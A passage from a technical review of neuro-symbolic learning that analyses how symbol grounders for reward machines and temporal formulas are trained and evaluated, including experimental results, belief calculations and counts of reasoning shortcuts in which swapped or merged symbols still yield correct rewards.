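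Two features of this study make the result look stronger than it is. Umili and colleagues ran each method ten times per formula and kept the seven runs with the highest training accuracy. This treats all methods alike and does not use the test data, but it removes the runs in which training failed, so the averages are too optimistic for anyone who trains a grounder once. They also report accuracy only on sequences, not on symbols. Sequence accuracy can be high even when symbols are mislabeled, including on balanced test sets such as theirs. For example, if the formula requires a sequence to contain either both a and b or neither, a grounder that always swaps the two digits still classifies every sequence correctly.

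The other main test uses CAVIAR, the staged surveillance videos used in the earlier example of 32 symbols. Manginas and colleagues selected videos with two people, and the model labels each frame as "meeting", "moving" (the two walk together) or "no event". The network classifies each person in a cropped image as walking, running, active or inactive, and the automaton derives the event from these activities and the distance between the two people. There are eight training videos and three test videos, averaging 411 frames each. Supervision is much denser than in the digit test because every frame has an event label.

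The score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three events and averages the results. Its maximum is 1. The table gives the mean and standard deviation on the test videos over ten runs, for three learning rates.

| | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDFA | 0.53 ± 0.16 | 0.85 ± 0.11 | 0.73 ± 0.18 |
| NeSyA | 0.60 ± 0.18 | 0.85 ± 0.20 | 0.81 ± 0.18 |
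| Image network with transformer | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.68 ± 0.16 | 0.78 ± 0.14 |
| Image network with recurrent network | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 0.35 ± 0.19 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |

The best scores are 0.85 for both automaton methods and 0.78 for the transformer, which has about ten times as many parameters. Manginas and colleagues had too few videos to set any aside for choosing a learning rate, and they advise caution because the results vary so much between runs. A lead of 0.07 with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.20 is weak evidence that the automaton methods are better. The difference in overfitting is clearer. At the middle learning rate, the transformer scored 1.00 on the training videos and 0.68 on the test videos, whereas DeepDFA scored 0.86 and 0.85.

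The event labels also favour the automaton methods. Manginas and colleagues used the automaton to generate the labels from the true activities, because the human annotations in the original data sometimes disagreed with it about when an event began or ended. A grounder that recognized every activity correctly would score 1, or very close to it. At the middle learning rate, the grounders had training scores of 0.86 and 0.87, so they made mistakes even on videos they had trained on. Neither paper reports how many activities they recognized, although the dataset includes a label for each.

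### Correct verdicts from wrong symbols

*Time to Reason* contains the most informative comparison, because Andreoni and colleagues measure symbols and verdicts separately. They adapted *LTLZinc* (2025), a benchmark generator that combines temporal formulas with relations between images, such as "all three digits differ". Supervision can range from one verdict per sequence to labels for every image, relation and machine state. Andreoni and colleagues object that the benchmark's own training procedure uses all of these labels and even pretrains the image classifier on labeled images. They removed the relations and kept only the verdicts as labels.

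At each step, their grounder takes three images as input, one from each of three parallel streams. A typical rule requires that whenever the first stream shows class 0, the second shows class 1 at that step or later. The full task combines one to four such rules, and each rule adds two classes. Each task has 800 training sequences of 2 to 10 steps, and the images show either MNIST digits or clothing. The table gives the results for digits with four rules and eight classes, averaged over ten runs. The last column is the time spent in the temporal part of the model during one pass through the training data.

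| Method | Symbols correct | Verdicts correct | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, product semantics | 92.7% | 96.7% | 0.05 |
| Fuzzy automaton, new loss | 91.5% | 96.5% | 1.97 |
| NeSyA | 88.4% | 95.5% | 5.08 |
| Formula, Łukasiewicz semantics | 35.4% | 87.3% | 0.01 |
| Formula, Gödel semantics | 22.8% | 82.8% | 0.01 |
| T-ILR | 22.8% | 82.8% | 0.48 |
| Fuzzy automaton, original loss | 22.0% | 86.7% | 1.91 |
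| Transformer, no formula | 18.4% | 87.5% | 0.01 |
| Recurrent network, no formula | 15.5% | 82.5% | 0.002 |

The original fuzzy automaton got 86.7% of the verdicts right but recognized only 22.0% of the symbols, where guessing would give 12.5%. This is probably because one verdict was much more common than the other. A random sequence seldom obeys four rules at once, so a model that nearly always answers "violates" is usually right. A second experiment, in which Andreoni and colleagues chose formulas that keep the two verdicts roughly balanced, supports this explanation. With eight classes, the model using Gödel semantics again recognized few of the symbols (at most 18%), but its accuracy on verdicts was only 50% to 57%.

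The four-point gap between NeSyA and product semantics in the table is not statistically significant, and in most other settings the three leading methods were within a point of each other. Their symbol accuracy falls as tasks grow. Averaged over both image sets and two families of rules, product semantics recognized 99.9% of symbols with two classes and 89.2% with eight.

These results also reverse the ranking from the *T-ILR* experiments, where T-ILR beat a fuzzy automaton that still used its original loss. With the new loss, the automaton does far better than T-ILR. T-ILR's accuracy is identical to that of plain Gödel evaluation in every setting, which suggests that the refinement step contributes nothing to learning in this task.

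Leaving out the automaton mainly improves speed. As the number of classes rose from two to eight, direct evaluation with product semantics never took more than 0.07 seconds per pass, while NeSyA's time grew from 0.14 to over 10 seconds on one family of rules. These times exclude building the automaton. With eight classes and sequences of 200 steps, direct evaluation took 1.6 seconds, the fuzzy automaton 23.8 and NeSyA 32.6. Symbol accuracy at that length was 95.6%, 92.2% and 95.0%, respectively.

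The robot's task has only four machine states, so the automaton requires little computation. A policy also needs the automaton because the belief over machine states tracks progress at every step. Direct evaluation works backward from the last image, so it can evaluate a finished sequence but does not provide this running record.

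## Training the symbol classifier and the policy together on one task

In the experiments on image sequences, the grounder learned from data collected in advance. A reinforcement learning agent has to collect its own data, and at first it acts almost at random. Its policy also uses the machine state as a memory, so it needs that state from the first episode, long before the grounder can supply it correctly. Umili and colleagues first trained the grounder and the policy together in *Visual Reward Machines* and then ran larger experiments in *Neural Reward Machines* and *DeepDFA*.

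### The training loop

The procedure is essentially the same in all three papers:

1. The designer writes the task into the automaton layer and freezes it. The grounder and the policy start with random weights.
2. At each step of an episode, the grounder and the automaton layer use the new observation to update the belief about the machine state. The policy receives features of the observation together with this belief and picks an action.
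3. The program saves the observations and rewards of every episode. Meanwhile, the policy learns from the same rewards.
4. After a set number of episodes, the program retrains the grounder to predict the saved rewards.
5. The agent returns to step 2 and acts on the beliefs that the new grounder produces.

The grounder only learns to predict rewards, not to obtain high ones as the policy does, so an episode that ends in lava can teach it as much as a successful one. If the grounder became perfect, the belief would always put probability 1 on the true machine state, and the agent would have an ordinary reward machine with the true labels.

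In *Neural Reward Machines*, the policy learns with Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a standard algorithm that trains two networks. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training makes the actor, which is the policy, more likely to choose an action that led to more reward than the critic predicted. Over a run of 10,000 episodes, the program updates the policy every five steps and retrains the grounder every 120 episodes, or 83 times in total, with up to 100 passes over the data each time. The grounder stays fixed between these rounds, so the policy can adapt to the beliefs the grounder produces. After each round, the same walk through the grid may produce a different belief, and the policy has to adapt again.

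When the observations are images, one network extracts features for the policy and a separate network serves as the grounder. The policy can therefore learn the way to the door even while the grounder mislabels the door. But the policy still needs the belief to determine whether the robot has already been to the pickaxe.

### How each learner limits the other

An untrained grounder gives the policy no useful memory of what the robot has done. Suppose it assigns each of the five symbols a probability of 0.2 on every image, in the task where the robot must visit the pickaxe and then the door. Each step then moves a fifth of the remaining belief to the state "lava touched". After ten steps, the belief in that state is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, and the belief that the robot has the pickaxe but has not yet finished is only 0.02. The belief depends only on how many steps have passed, not on where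 the robot has been.

A poor policy, in turn, collects poor data for the grounder. A robot that wanders around its starting cell mostly sees empty cells and receives the same reward at almost every step. Some symbols also have no effect until the agent is fairly competent. *Visual Reward Machines* uses the longer grid-world task with the gem, where stepping on the door has the same effect on the machine state as stepping on an empty cell until the robot has both the pickaxe and the gem. Umili and colleagues point out that the grounder can therefore learn "door" only from episodes that complete the task.

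The first experiment trained the grounder without a policy. It used 40 prepared episodes of 30 steps each, half of them successful, and split them into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The grounder could not tell the gem from the pickaxe because the two are interchangeable in the task, but this did not affect its reward predictions. An image network combined with a recurrent network, without access to the task, reached a sequence accuracy of only 40% and almost never predicted the two rarest reward values.

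They then let the agent collect its own data for 1,000 episodes, retraining the grounder every 40 episodes, and ran the experiment with three random seeds. The agent earned more reward than one with a recurrent network. Its accuracy in predicting rewards was high almost from the start, but its accuracy in recognizing symbols reached its best level only after 800 episodes. This is probably because early episodes contain little except empty cells and unchanged rewards, which even a bad grounder predicts well. An agent's accuracy in predicting rewards on its own data therefore doesn't reliably show whether it recognizes the symbols.

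### Why stored beliefs go out of date

A2C is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns from each experience once, right after collecting it. Off-policy algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them many times, which usually reduces the amount of experience they need. With a known labeling function, each entry in the buffer can hold the observation, the machine state, the action, the reward and what came next. In *DeepDFA*, Umili and colleagues explain that this scheme fails while the grounder is still learning, because the belief in each entry comes from the grounder in use at the time, and the current grounder may give a different one.

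For example, suppose an early grounder labels the pickaxe as a gem. When the robot visits the pickaxe, the belief stays at "nothing done yet". The robot then reaches the door and receives a reward of 1, so the buffer now contains an entry that records a reward for going to the door when nothing has been done. Later, the grounder learns to recognize the pickaxe, and "nothing done yet" then means what the designer intended. If the policy trains on the old entry, it learns to skip the pickaxe.

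One remedy is to store whole episodes and recompute the beliefs with the current grounder before each use. The program would have to process each episode from the beginning instead of picking out single steps, because the belief at step 20, for example, depends on all the earlier images.

Counterfactual experience raises a related problem. When the machine and the labels are known, the program can use one real step to generate an artificial one for every machine state. If the robot steps on the door without the pickaxe, the program can add what would have happened with it. This speeds up learning considerably when the label is right. When the label is wrong, the artificial rewards are wrong too, whereas the rewards in the replay buffer come from the environment. Umili and colleagues therefore use only A2C and leave off-policy training to future work.

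### What sparse and dense rewards reveal about the symbols

*Neural Reward Machines* and *DeepDFA* illustrate the effect of reward density with a task in which the robot must visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. The task's automaton has eight states. A sparse reward has the same value in all of them except the one in which all three visits are complete. The dense reward depends on the distance to that state, which is the number of visits remaining, so the eight states have four different reward values.

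Suppose the robot completes the task at step 10, and an untrained grounder gives every symbol a probability of 0.2. With the dense reward, suppose the value rises at steps 3, 7 and 10. The table shows the probability of each symbol on each image, given the full reward sequence.

| Image | Sparse: pickaxe, lava, door (each) | Sparse: gem, empty (each) | Dense: pickaxe, lava, door (each) | Dense: gem, empty (each) |
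|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4–6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 8–9 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

With the sparse reward, the last image must show one of the three targets, but the probabilities for the first nine images barely move from 0.2. With the dense reward, it also follows that images 3 and 7 show targets and that the first two do not. In practice the grounder learns somewhat less than this, because its loss is computed separately for each step.

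The dense reward also provides information when the agent fails, because it rises even if the robot finds one target and then gets lost. With a sparse reward, failed episodes give the grounder some feedback at first, although Umili and colleagues say they give none. For the untrained grounder above, the probability of missing at least one target in 30 steps is only about 0.004, so a reward of 0 at step 30 produces a large loss. Training on that loss lowers the scores of all three targets on all 30 images and raises those of "gem" and "empty". A grounder that labels everything "empty" predicts every reward in every failed episode, so once training reaches that point, further failures have no effect.

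Neither the sparse nor the dense reward can show which of the three targets the robot reached last, because the three are interchangeable in the task. Umili and colleagues raise this as another objection to the sparse reward. Given every possible trace, though, both rewards would determine the symbols equally well in this task. The advantage of the dense reward is that the grounder needs far fewer episodes and can learn before the robot first succeeds.

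Forbidden symbols are easier to learn under either scheme. If the reward drops to the failure value at step 12, the image at step 12 must show a forbidden item. If lava is the only forbidden item, the drop in effect labels that image as lava. An agent can also find lava by acting at random.

### Results with dense rewards

Umili and colleagues tested the loop in two versions of the grid world. In the map environment, the observation is the robot's pair of coordinates. In the image environment, it is a colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels that shows the robot in the grid. There are eight tasks in two classes:

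- The visiting tasks require a and b in any order; a, b and c in any order; a and then b; or a and then b, with c at any time.
- The avoidance tasks require a and b, either in any order or in a fixed one, and forbid one or two other symbols.

The experiments compared three agents, all trained with A2C. The first uses a recurrent network for memory and learns from rewards alone. The NRM learns from rewards and is also given the automaton. The third agent has a reward machine with both the automaton and the true labels. A perfect grounder would make the NRM equivalent to the third agent, so the third agent's results serve as an upper bound. Returns, meaning the total reward per episode, are scaled to a maximum of 100.

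In the 2024 experiments, with five random seeds per task, the NRM's learning curves lay between those of the recurrent network and the agent with the true labels. They were generally closer to the latter, especially in the map environment. The recurrent network often settled early on a poor policy, particularly in the avoidance tasks. Umili and colleagues found the same pattern with ten seeds in *DeepDFA*, where the agent with the true labels always reached the maximum return and the NRM came close to it.

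The automaton therefore helps even when nobody has told the agent what its symbols look like. Neither paper's reinforcement learning experiments can show whether the agent learned the intended symbols. They report returns but not symbol accuracy, which the smaller study from 2023 did report. In each of the eight tasks, the grounder could also confuse at least two symbols without changing the reward.

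The perception problem is also very easy. Pannacci and colleagues note that the items in the 2024 experiments stay in the same cells in every episode, so the grounder only has to recognize one image for each item. Only the robot's position changes, so the grounder could learn "third cell in the second row" instead of "pickaxe". In the map environment it has to learn positions, because coordinates contain no information about what an item looks like. The grounder would probably fail if the pickaxe were in a different cell. In their own experiments, Pannacci and colleagues place the items at random in every episode.

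The dense reward may also make both the grounder and the automaton unnecessary in some tasks. In tasks that require only a and then b, with or without forbidden items, every machine state has a different distance to the goal. If each state gives its own reward value at every step, as in a Moore machine, the last reward identifies the machine state exactly, and an agent could just add that reward to its observation. The published comparisons do not include such an agent. A grounder would still have an advantage after training, when the agent may have to work without rewards, but the experiments report only returns during training.

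### Results with sparse rewards

In *DeepDFA*, Umili and colleagues repeated all the experiments with a sparse reward for success and failure. The lowest possible return is 0 in the visiting tasks, which the agent cannot irreversibly fail, and −100 in the avoidance tasks. All three agents did worse than with the dense reward:

| | Visiting tasks | Avoidance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine with true labels | about 70–80, then declines | about 0 |
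| NRM | lower than with true labels | about 0 |
| Recurrent network | slightly below the NRM | not stated separately |

The decline in the first row shows that learning the symbols is only part of the problem. Even an agent that recognizes every item must complete the task by chance before it receives any reward, and what it has learned can later deteriorate. Umili and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration but do not pursue better exploration strategies. The further gap between the true-label agent and the NRM in the visiting tasks comes from having to learn the symbols. They attribute this gap to the grounder's lack of feedback, which makes the automaton nearly useless to the policy. Since the results are averages over the four visiting tasks, a return of 70 to 80 may also combine easy tasks the agent solves almost every time with harder ones it rarely solves.

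Umili and colleagues attribute the return of 0 in the avoidance tasks to agents that have learned to avoid the forbidden items but do not reach their goals. A robot that never left an empty cell would also get a return of 0. They were surprised that the NRM did better than the agent with the true labels in the image environment.

They count the avoidance tasks among the method's successes because the NRM matches the upper bound with less knowledge. This is weak evidence for grounding. Avoiding lava requires no memory, since the current image shows where the robot is and the penalty comes immediately, so a policy could learn to stay away from certain cells while ignoring the belief. The comparison is also uninformative because the agent with the true labels did not complete the tasks.

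The results also do not show that a sparse reward is generally too weak to teach symbols. Methods for image sequences learned to recognize digits from one label per sequence, but their training data contained every short trace. The reward here is an equally simple signal, but the agent rarely produces the traces that would make it informative. An experiment that gave the grounder successful episodes, as the first experiment in *Visual Reward Machines* did with a dense reward, could test whether the problem is the weak signal or the lack of informative traces. Pannacci and colleagues instead replace the dense reward with many different tasks that share one grounder.

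### Who computes the reward

A simulator that gives the rewards could also give the labels. This suggests a broader objection to the setting, that anyone who can reward the robot for visiting the pickaxe before the door must already have the labeling function. The usual definition of the reward supports this objection. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) derives the reward for any trajectory from a labeling function and a reward machine. Pannacci and colleagues also define their reward through the true labeling function, although the agent has no access to that function.

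The objection holds for simulators but not for every source of reward. The reward depends on the labels, but someone may be able to observe the result without writing the labels down. For example, a customer knows whether the right parcel arrived undamaged without having watched the robot collect it. Sometimes the state of the environment shows the result. If a door opens only for an agent carrying the key, an open door proves that the agent visited the key before the door.

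Research on learning from human feedback describes similar situations. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, argue that in robotics and self-driving cars it is easier to judge a complete trajectory as good or bad than to provide a reward at each step. They prove that an agent can learn efficiently from one such verdict per episode if the verdicts follow a certain type of statistical model. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) adds that people may refuse to judge every step, or may take too long to do so. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), the judge is even closer to a reward machine. This person watches the whole trajectory and keeps track of a hidden state, which may record the order of events, but gives only one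 overall score. The agent there has to learn how the hidden state changes, whereas an NRM is given this from the start.

A human judge of this kind knows what a pickaxe is, so the meaning of the symbols still comes from someone who already knows it. The judge does less work, however, giving one answer per episode instead of thirty labels. Most of that saving is lost with the dense reward, because rewarding progress at every step requires the judge to follow the machine state throughout the episode, which is nearly as much work as labeling the images. This makes the dense reward harder to justify than the sparse one, yet the NRM comes closest to the true-label agent with the dense reward and performs worst on visiting tasks with the sparse reward.

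Feedback can also fall between these two extremes. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) has the judge rate parts of a trajectory, such as passing an intersection or parking, and studies how much it helps to give feedback more often. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) keeps a single judgment per episode but allows several grades. For the task with three targets, the judge could give a grade from 0 to 3 for the number of targets the robot visited, without saying when it visited them. An NRM could use such grades if training compared only its last prediction with the judge's grade, as the image-sequence methods do with their verdicts.

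The single-task experiments do not test any of these cases. Their simulators compute the reward from the true labels at every step and without errors, whereas a person would sometimes judge wrongly or inconsistently. In the map environment, the labels would also be easy to write by hand. Krug and Neider propose machines whose transitions depend on formulas over the observation. With items in fixed positions, a condition such as "x = 3 and y = 2" would identify the pickaxe. The image environment is closer to the intended use because its labels are harder to write.

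## Swapped and merged symbols that the reward cannot reveal

As the identical columns for "gem" and "empty" in the robot's transition table showed, an agent can earn the full reward with a grounder that is wrong about what it sees. If the grounder recognizes the other three symbols, it can treat these two in any of four ways and still predict every reward on every possible trace:

| Output for a gem | Output for an empty cell | |
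|---|---|---|
| gem | empty | correct |
| empty | gem | swap |
| empty | empty | merge |
| gem | gem | merge |

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows why such reasoning shortcuts can be dangerous. In their example, a car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights always makes the right decision, so no amount of driving data corrects it. If an engineer then reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians.

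### A wrong grounder as a map between symbols

A map α from symbols to symbols can describe a consistent mistake. For each true symbol, α gives the symbol that the grounder outputs instead. The correct grounder corresponds to the identity, which sends every symbol to itself. A reasoning shortcut is any other map that leaves every observed output unchanged when it relabels the observed traces. Marconato and colleagues count the maps that fit the data with a formula that, for traces, becomes:

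**number of fitting maps = Σ_α 1{φ(α(x)) = φ(x) for every trace x in D}**

D is the set of observed traces, φ(x) is the sequence of outputs the machine produces on x, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With n symbols, the sum runs over all nⁿ maps. The identity map always satisfies the condition, so the count is at least 1, and a count of exactly 1 means there are no shortcuts. A later overview by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, excludes the identity, so its counts are one lower.

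The original formula covers tasks without time and lets α rearrange whole combinations of symbols, which greatly increases the number of maps that fit. In the task "a, then b" with the symbols a, b and empty, 7 of the 27 three-step traces succeed. A network that read all three images together could map each successful trace to any successful trace and each failed trace to any failed trace, so 7⁷ × 20²⁰, or about 9 × 10³¹, maps would fit. A grounder that reads one image at a time has only 3³ = 27 possible maps, and only the identity fits.

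Marconato and colleagues observed the same effect in digit addition, with every combination of digits in the training data. They trained three kinds of model until they had 30 nearly perfect ones of each. Depending on the kind, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut. No model learned a shortcut when they forced the networks to handle each digit separately.

An NRM's grounder processes each image separately, so it avoids this large family of shortcuts. The remaining shortcuts come from the formula or from gaps in the agent's experience.

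### Symbols that no trace can tell apart

In their 2023 paper on image sequences, Umili and colleagues studied the part that comes from the formula. They call two symbols indistinguishable if swapping them throughout any trace never changes whether the trace satisfies the formula. In their example, a small pyramid, brick 0 rests on bricks 1 and 2, so both must be placed first. Bricks 1 and 2 play the same role in this rule. A grounder that swaps them names only one of the three bricks correctly, yet it gives the same verdicts as a grounder that names all three correctly.

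Checking one pair of symbols at a time misses ambiguities that appear only when several pairs are swapped together. In the second example from Umili and colleagues, a gate has two pillars, with brick 0 on brick 2 and brick 1 on brick 3. Swapping only the upper bricks or only the lower ones breaks the rule, but swapping both pairs exchanges the pillars and leaves the rule unchanged, so the grounder's accuracy on symbols will be either 100% or 0%. They therefore extended the definition to several simultaneous swaps, and call a symbol groundable if no such set of swaps makes it indistinguishable from another.

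This definition still misses rotations. Suppose a patrol robot succeeds as soon as it moves directly from station a to b, from b to c, or from c to a. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the task unchanged, but exchanging only two stations reverses the direction of the patrol. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) prove that, for tasks defined by logical constraints, ruling out every swap of two symbols is necessary but not sufficient for a task to have no shortcuts.

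*Neural Reward Machines* uses a wider definition, in which a symbol is ungroundable if some map changes it and leaves the formula logically equivalent. This covers rotations as well as merges, in which two things receive the same symbol. The paper calls such maps unremovable reasoning shortcuts, because even a dataset with every possible trace would not eliminate them. They depend only on the formula, so a designer can find them before training, without images or the labeling function.

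### The counts for eight tasks

Umili and colleagues counted the maps that fit each of their eight grid-world tasks. With five symbols, a to e, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 candidate maps.

For "visit a and b in any order", the trace a, b must still succeed after relabeling, so α must either keep a and b or swap them, which gives two possibilities. α cannot send any other symbol to a or b. If it sent c to a and kept b, for example, the failed trace c, b would become a success. So c, d and e must each go to c, d or e, which gives 3³ = 27 possibilities. The total is 2 × 27 = 54, the number Umili and colleagues report.

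The other seven counts follow in the same way. If the order matters, a must stay a and b must stay b. A forbidden symbol can become only a forbidden symbol, because nothing else causes failure.

Umili and colleagues publish only the totals, which include the correct map. The last three columns below follow from the derivation. "One-to-one" maps are the identity and the maps that only exchange or rotate symbols. The final column ignores what happens to symbols that are not in the formula.

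| Task | All fitting maps | One-to-one | With a merge | Ways to read the mentioned symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b | 2! × 3³ = 54 | 12 | 42 | 2 |
| Visit a, b and c | 3! × 2² = 24 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| a, then b | 3³ = 27 | 6 | 21 | 1 |
| a, then b, and visit c | 2² = 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Visit a and b, avoid c | 2! × 2² = 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Visit a and b, avoid c and d | 2! × 2² = 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
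| a, then b, avoid c | 2² = 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a, then b, avoid c and d | 2² = 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A grounder can merge two symbols and still predict every reward if and only if the symbols have identical columns in the smallest machine for the task. Suppose a grounder gives gems and lava the same name and still predicts every reward. Replacing a gem with lava anywhere in a trace doesn't change the grounder's output, so the predicted rewards stay the same. Since the predictions are always right, the true rewards must also stay the same. Gems and lava are therefore interchangeable at every point of every trace, which means that their columns are identical.

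Two forbidden symbols meet this condition. If the robot must avoid both gems and lava, each leads directly to the failure state, so the reward cannot reveal the error when a grounder labels both "lava". The error would matter in a later task that requires reaching a gem. In a task that requires visiting two targets, the grounder can swap their symbols undetected but not merge them, because the machine has to track separately whether the robot has reached each one.

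Symbols that can merge can also swap, so any task with an unremovable shortcut has one that is one-to-one. A designer who only wants to know whether shortcuts exist can therefore check 5! = 120 maps instead of 3,125. Takemura and colleagues also concentrate on one-to-one maps, but for the first task that restriction would leave out 42 of the 54 fitting maps.

Many of the fitting maps are wrong only about symbols that the task does not use. In "a, then b", all 26 wrong maps get a and b right and confuse only c, d and e. Umili and colleagues report averages of 27.3 maps for the four visiting tasks and 6 for the four avoidance tasks, and conclude that symbols become easier to ground as the tasks become more difficult. But the avoidance tasks have lower counts mainly because their formulas mention more of the five symbols. The order reverses in the last column, where the averages are 2.5 for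 the visiting tasks and 3.75 for the avoidance tasks.

They also regard 27 out of 3,125 as low enough to make the tasks suitable for grounding. The proportion is not very informative, though, because a few episodes would rule out most of the 3,125 maps. If even one incorrect map remains, a designer who wants correct symbols may not get them.

None of these maps affects the policy on the task itself. If two histories lead to the same machine state after relabeling, every continuation earns the same rewards after both, so they also lead to the same state in the smallest true machine. The mislabeled state therefore contains all the information in the correct one. The best policy earns just as much with either, so even a perfect return cannot rule out an unremovable shortcut.

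### How training settles on one assignment

When several assignments fit equally well, the starting weights decide which one the grounder learns. Suppose the task is "visit a and b", image 1 truly shows a, and image 2 truly shows b. To keep the example small, the grounder chooses only between these two symbols. It gives image 1 a probability x of being a and image 2 a probability y of being a. After both images, the automaton layer predicts success with the probability

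**f(x, y) = x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y.**

The first term is the probability of reading the images as a, b, and the second is the probability of reading them as b, a. Since the episode succeeded, training pushes f toward 1. f reaches its maximum of 1 both at x = 1, y = 0, which is correct, and at x = 0, y = 1, which swaps the symbols.

Between them, f has a saddle point at x = y = 0.5, where its value is 0.5. Its derivatives there, 1 − 2y with respect to x and 1 − 2x with respect to y, are both zero. From this point, f falls if x and y rise or fall together, and rises if one rises and the other falls.

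A grounder that starts at x = 0.55 and y = 0.45 has derivatives of 0.1 and −0.1, so training raises x, lowers y and reaches the correct assignment. If it starts at x = 0.45 and y = 0.55, the signs reverse and training reaches the swapped one. If the two scores can change independently, the outcome depends only on whether x or y is larger at the start.

With random initial weights, the grounder is equally likely to learn the correct labels for a and b or the swapped ones. Exchanging its output units for a and b turns any set of initial weights into an equally probable one, and training then proceeds the same way with the two labels swapped. The same argument applies when the policy trains alongside the grounder, provided that the policy's initial weights don't favour one machine state over another. With three interchangeable targets, there are 3! = 6 ways to assign the names, so a run that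 learns to predict the rewards has a 1 in 6 chance of naming all three correctly, however long it trains.

Average accuracy can hide this pattern. If half the runs get the pickaxe and the gem right and the other half swap them, the average looks like that of a grounder that is somewhat unreliable on both, although no run produced such a grounder. Umili and colleagues, whose longer grid-world task has this ambiguity, report mean accuracy over the best eight of ten runs.

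A grounder's confidence also doesn't show whether its assignment is correct. Ideally, a grounder that cannot tell the two assignments apart would remain undecided. But the layer treats its guesses as independent, so at x = y = 0.5 it also gives weight to the impossible readings a, a and b, b. Training removes this error by making the grounder certain of one assignment. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes the same problem for two handwritten digits with a label that is 1 when they differ.

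When symbols are merged, by contrast, a grounder can keep assigning probability to both "gem" and "empty", because the reward cannot correct the ratio between the two. There is no reason to expect these probabilities to be equal, since their ratio depends on the initial weights and on how much the images resemble each other.

### Searching for the shortcuts

The definition of an unremovable shortcut refers to every possible trace, and there are infinitely many. Umili and colleagues get around this with a search that starts from short traces and lengthens them. Every map begins as a candidate with its own list of traces, which at first contains all traces of length one. The search then repeats these steps:

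1. For each candidate map, compare the machine's outputs on the original and the relabeled traces in its list. Discard the map if any output differs.
2. Extend the traces of the surviving maps by one symbol, but leave out extensions that cannot reveal anything new.
3. Stop when no list has grown.

Discarding a map early is safe because a map that fails on a short trace also fails on every longer trace that begins with it. The number of fitting maps therefore never rises as the traces get longer, and the count at any length is an upper limit on the count at greater lengths.

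Two rules keep the lists short. The search stops extending a trace once the original and relabeled versions have both reached absorbing states and their outputs agree, because no continuation can then distinguish them. An absorbing state is one the machine never leaves, such as "lava touched". The search also skips a new symbol if it would change neither machine's state, because the longer trace would then behave exactly like the shorter one.

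For the robot's task of reaching the pickaxe and then the door while avoiding lava, the search ends quickly. At length one, only lava produces a reward of −1, so lava must map to itself and the other four symbols can map to anything except lava. This leaves 4⁴ = 256 of the 3,125 maps. At length two, the trace pickaxe, door produces the first reward of 1. Both symbols must therefore map to themselves, and neither "gem" nor "empty" can map to either of them, which leaves four maps. For each of these, the search examines 19 traces, none longer than three symbols. Without the two rules, there would be 155 traces up to that length, and the search would have no stopping point.

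On the eight tasks, the search took 0.2 to 1.0 seconds. A brute-force program that checked, for every map, whether the original and relabeled formulas were logically equivalent took 214 to 668 seconds. The search was roughly 650 to 2,400 times faster.

The search has a weakness that doesn't show up in these tasks. Its second rule recognizes a repeated state only if a single symbol leaves the machine where it was. That is enough for all eight tasks, because their machines either stay put or move forward. But under the "response" rule from the digit experiments, where every a must be followed later by a b, the trace a, b, a, b keeps moving the machine back and forth between two states, so the search as described would lengthen it forever. A designer can avoid this by running the original and relabeled machines side by side and recording which pairs of states occur. A map fails if any reachable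 pair gives two different outputs. The robot's machine has four states, so each map requires checking at most 16 pairs.

The number of maps is harder to limit. The search begins with all of them, so ten symbols would require ten billion candidates, and the 32 symbols of the surveillance videos about 10⁴⁸. A first pass for identical columns quickly finds all the merges, but the number of remaining one-to-one maps still grows as n!. Takemura and colleagues show that in their version of the problem, a given shortcut is quick to verify, but deciding that none exists is coNP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Their result concerns arbitrary logical constraints, and the problem can be much easier for an automaton with few states and symbols.

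### Mistakes on single images

A map from symbols to symbols assumes that the grounder makes the same mistake on every image of a given symbol, but a neural network can label those images differently. In a five-by-five grid with one pickaxe, one door, one lava cell and one gem, the other 21 cells are empty. The robot's reward does not depend on whether a cell is empty or holds the gem, so the grounder can label each of these 22 cells "gem" or "empty" independently. That allows 2²² labelings, more than four million, compared with only four if every image of a symbol must get the same label.

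Targets can also have mistakes that vary from image to image. Suppose the robot must visit the pickaxe and the gem in either order, and each episode places one of each at random. A grounder could swap the two in some layouts and name them correctly in others. Its reward predictions would still be perfect as long as it was consistent within each episode. The formula does not rule out such a pattern, but it is unlikely because networks tend to treat similar images alike.

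Unlike these swaps and merges, ordinary recognition errors affect the predicted rewards, at least sometimes, so more training or a better network can reduce them. An average accuracy, such as the 89% that the best method of Andreoni and colleagues reached with eight classes, does not distinguish these kinds of mistake. If the eight classes are equally common, every run may have misread about a tenth of the images, or fewer than half of the runs may have swapped two classes and there were no other errors. A table for each run comparing true with predicted symbols would separate these cases, but building one requires labels.

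### Shortcuts from narrow experience

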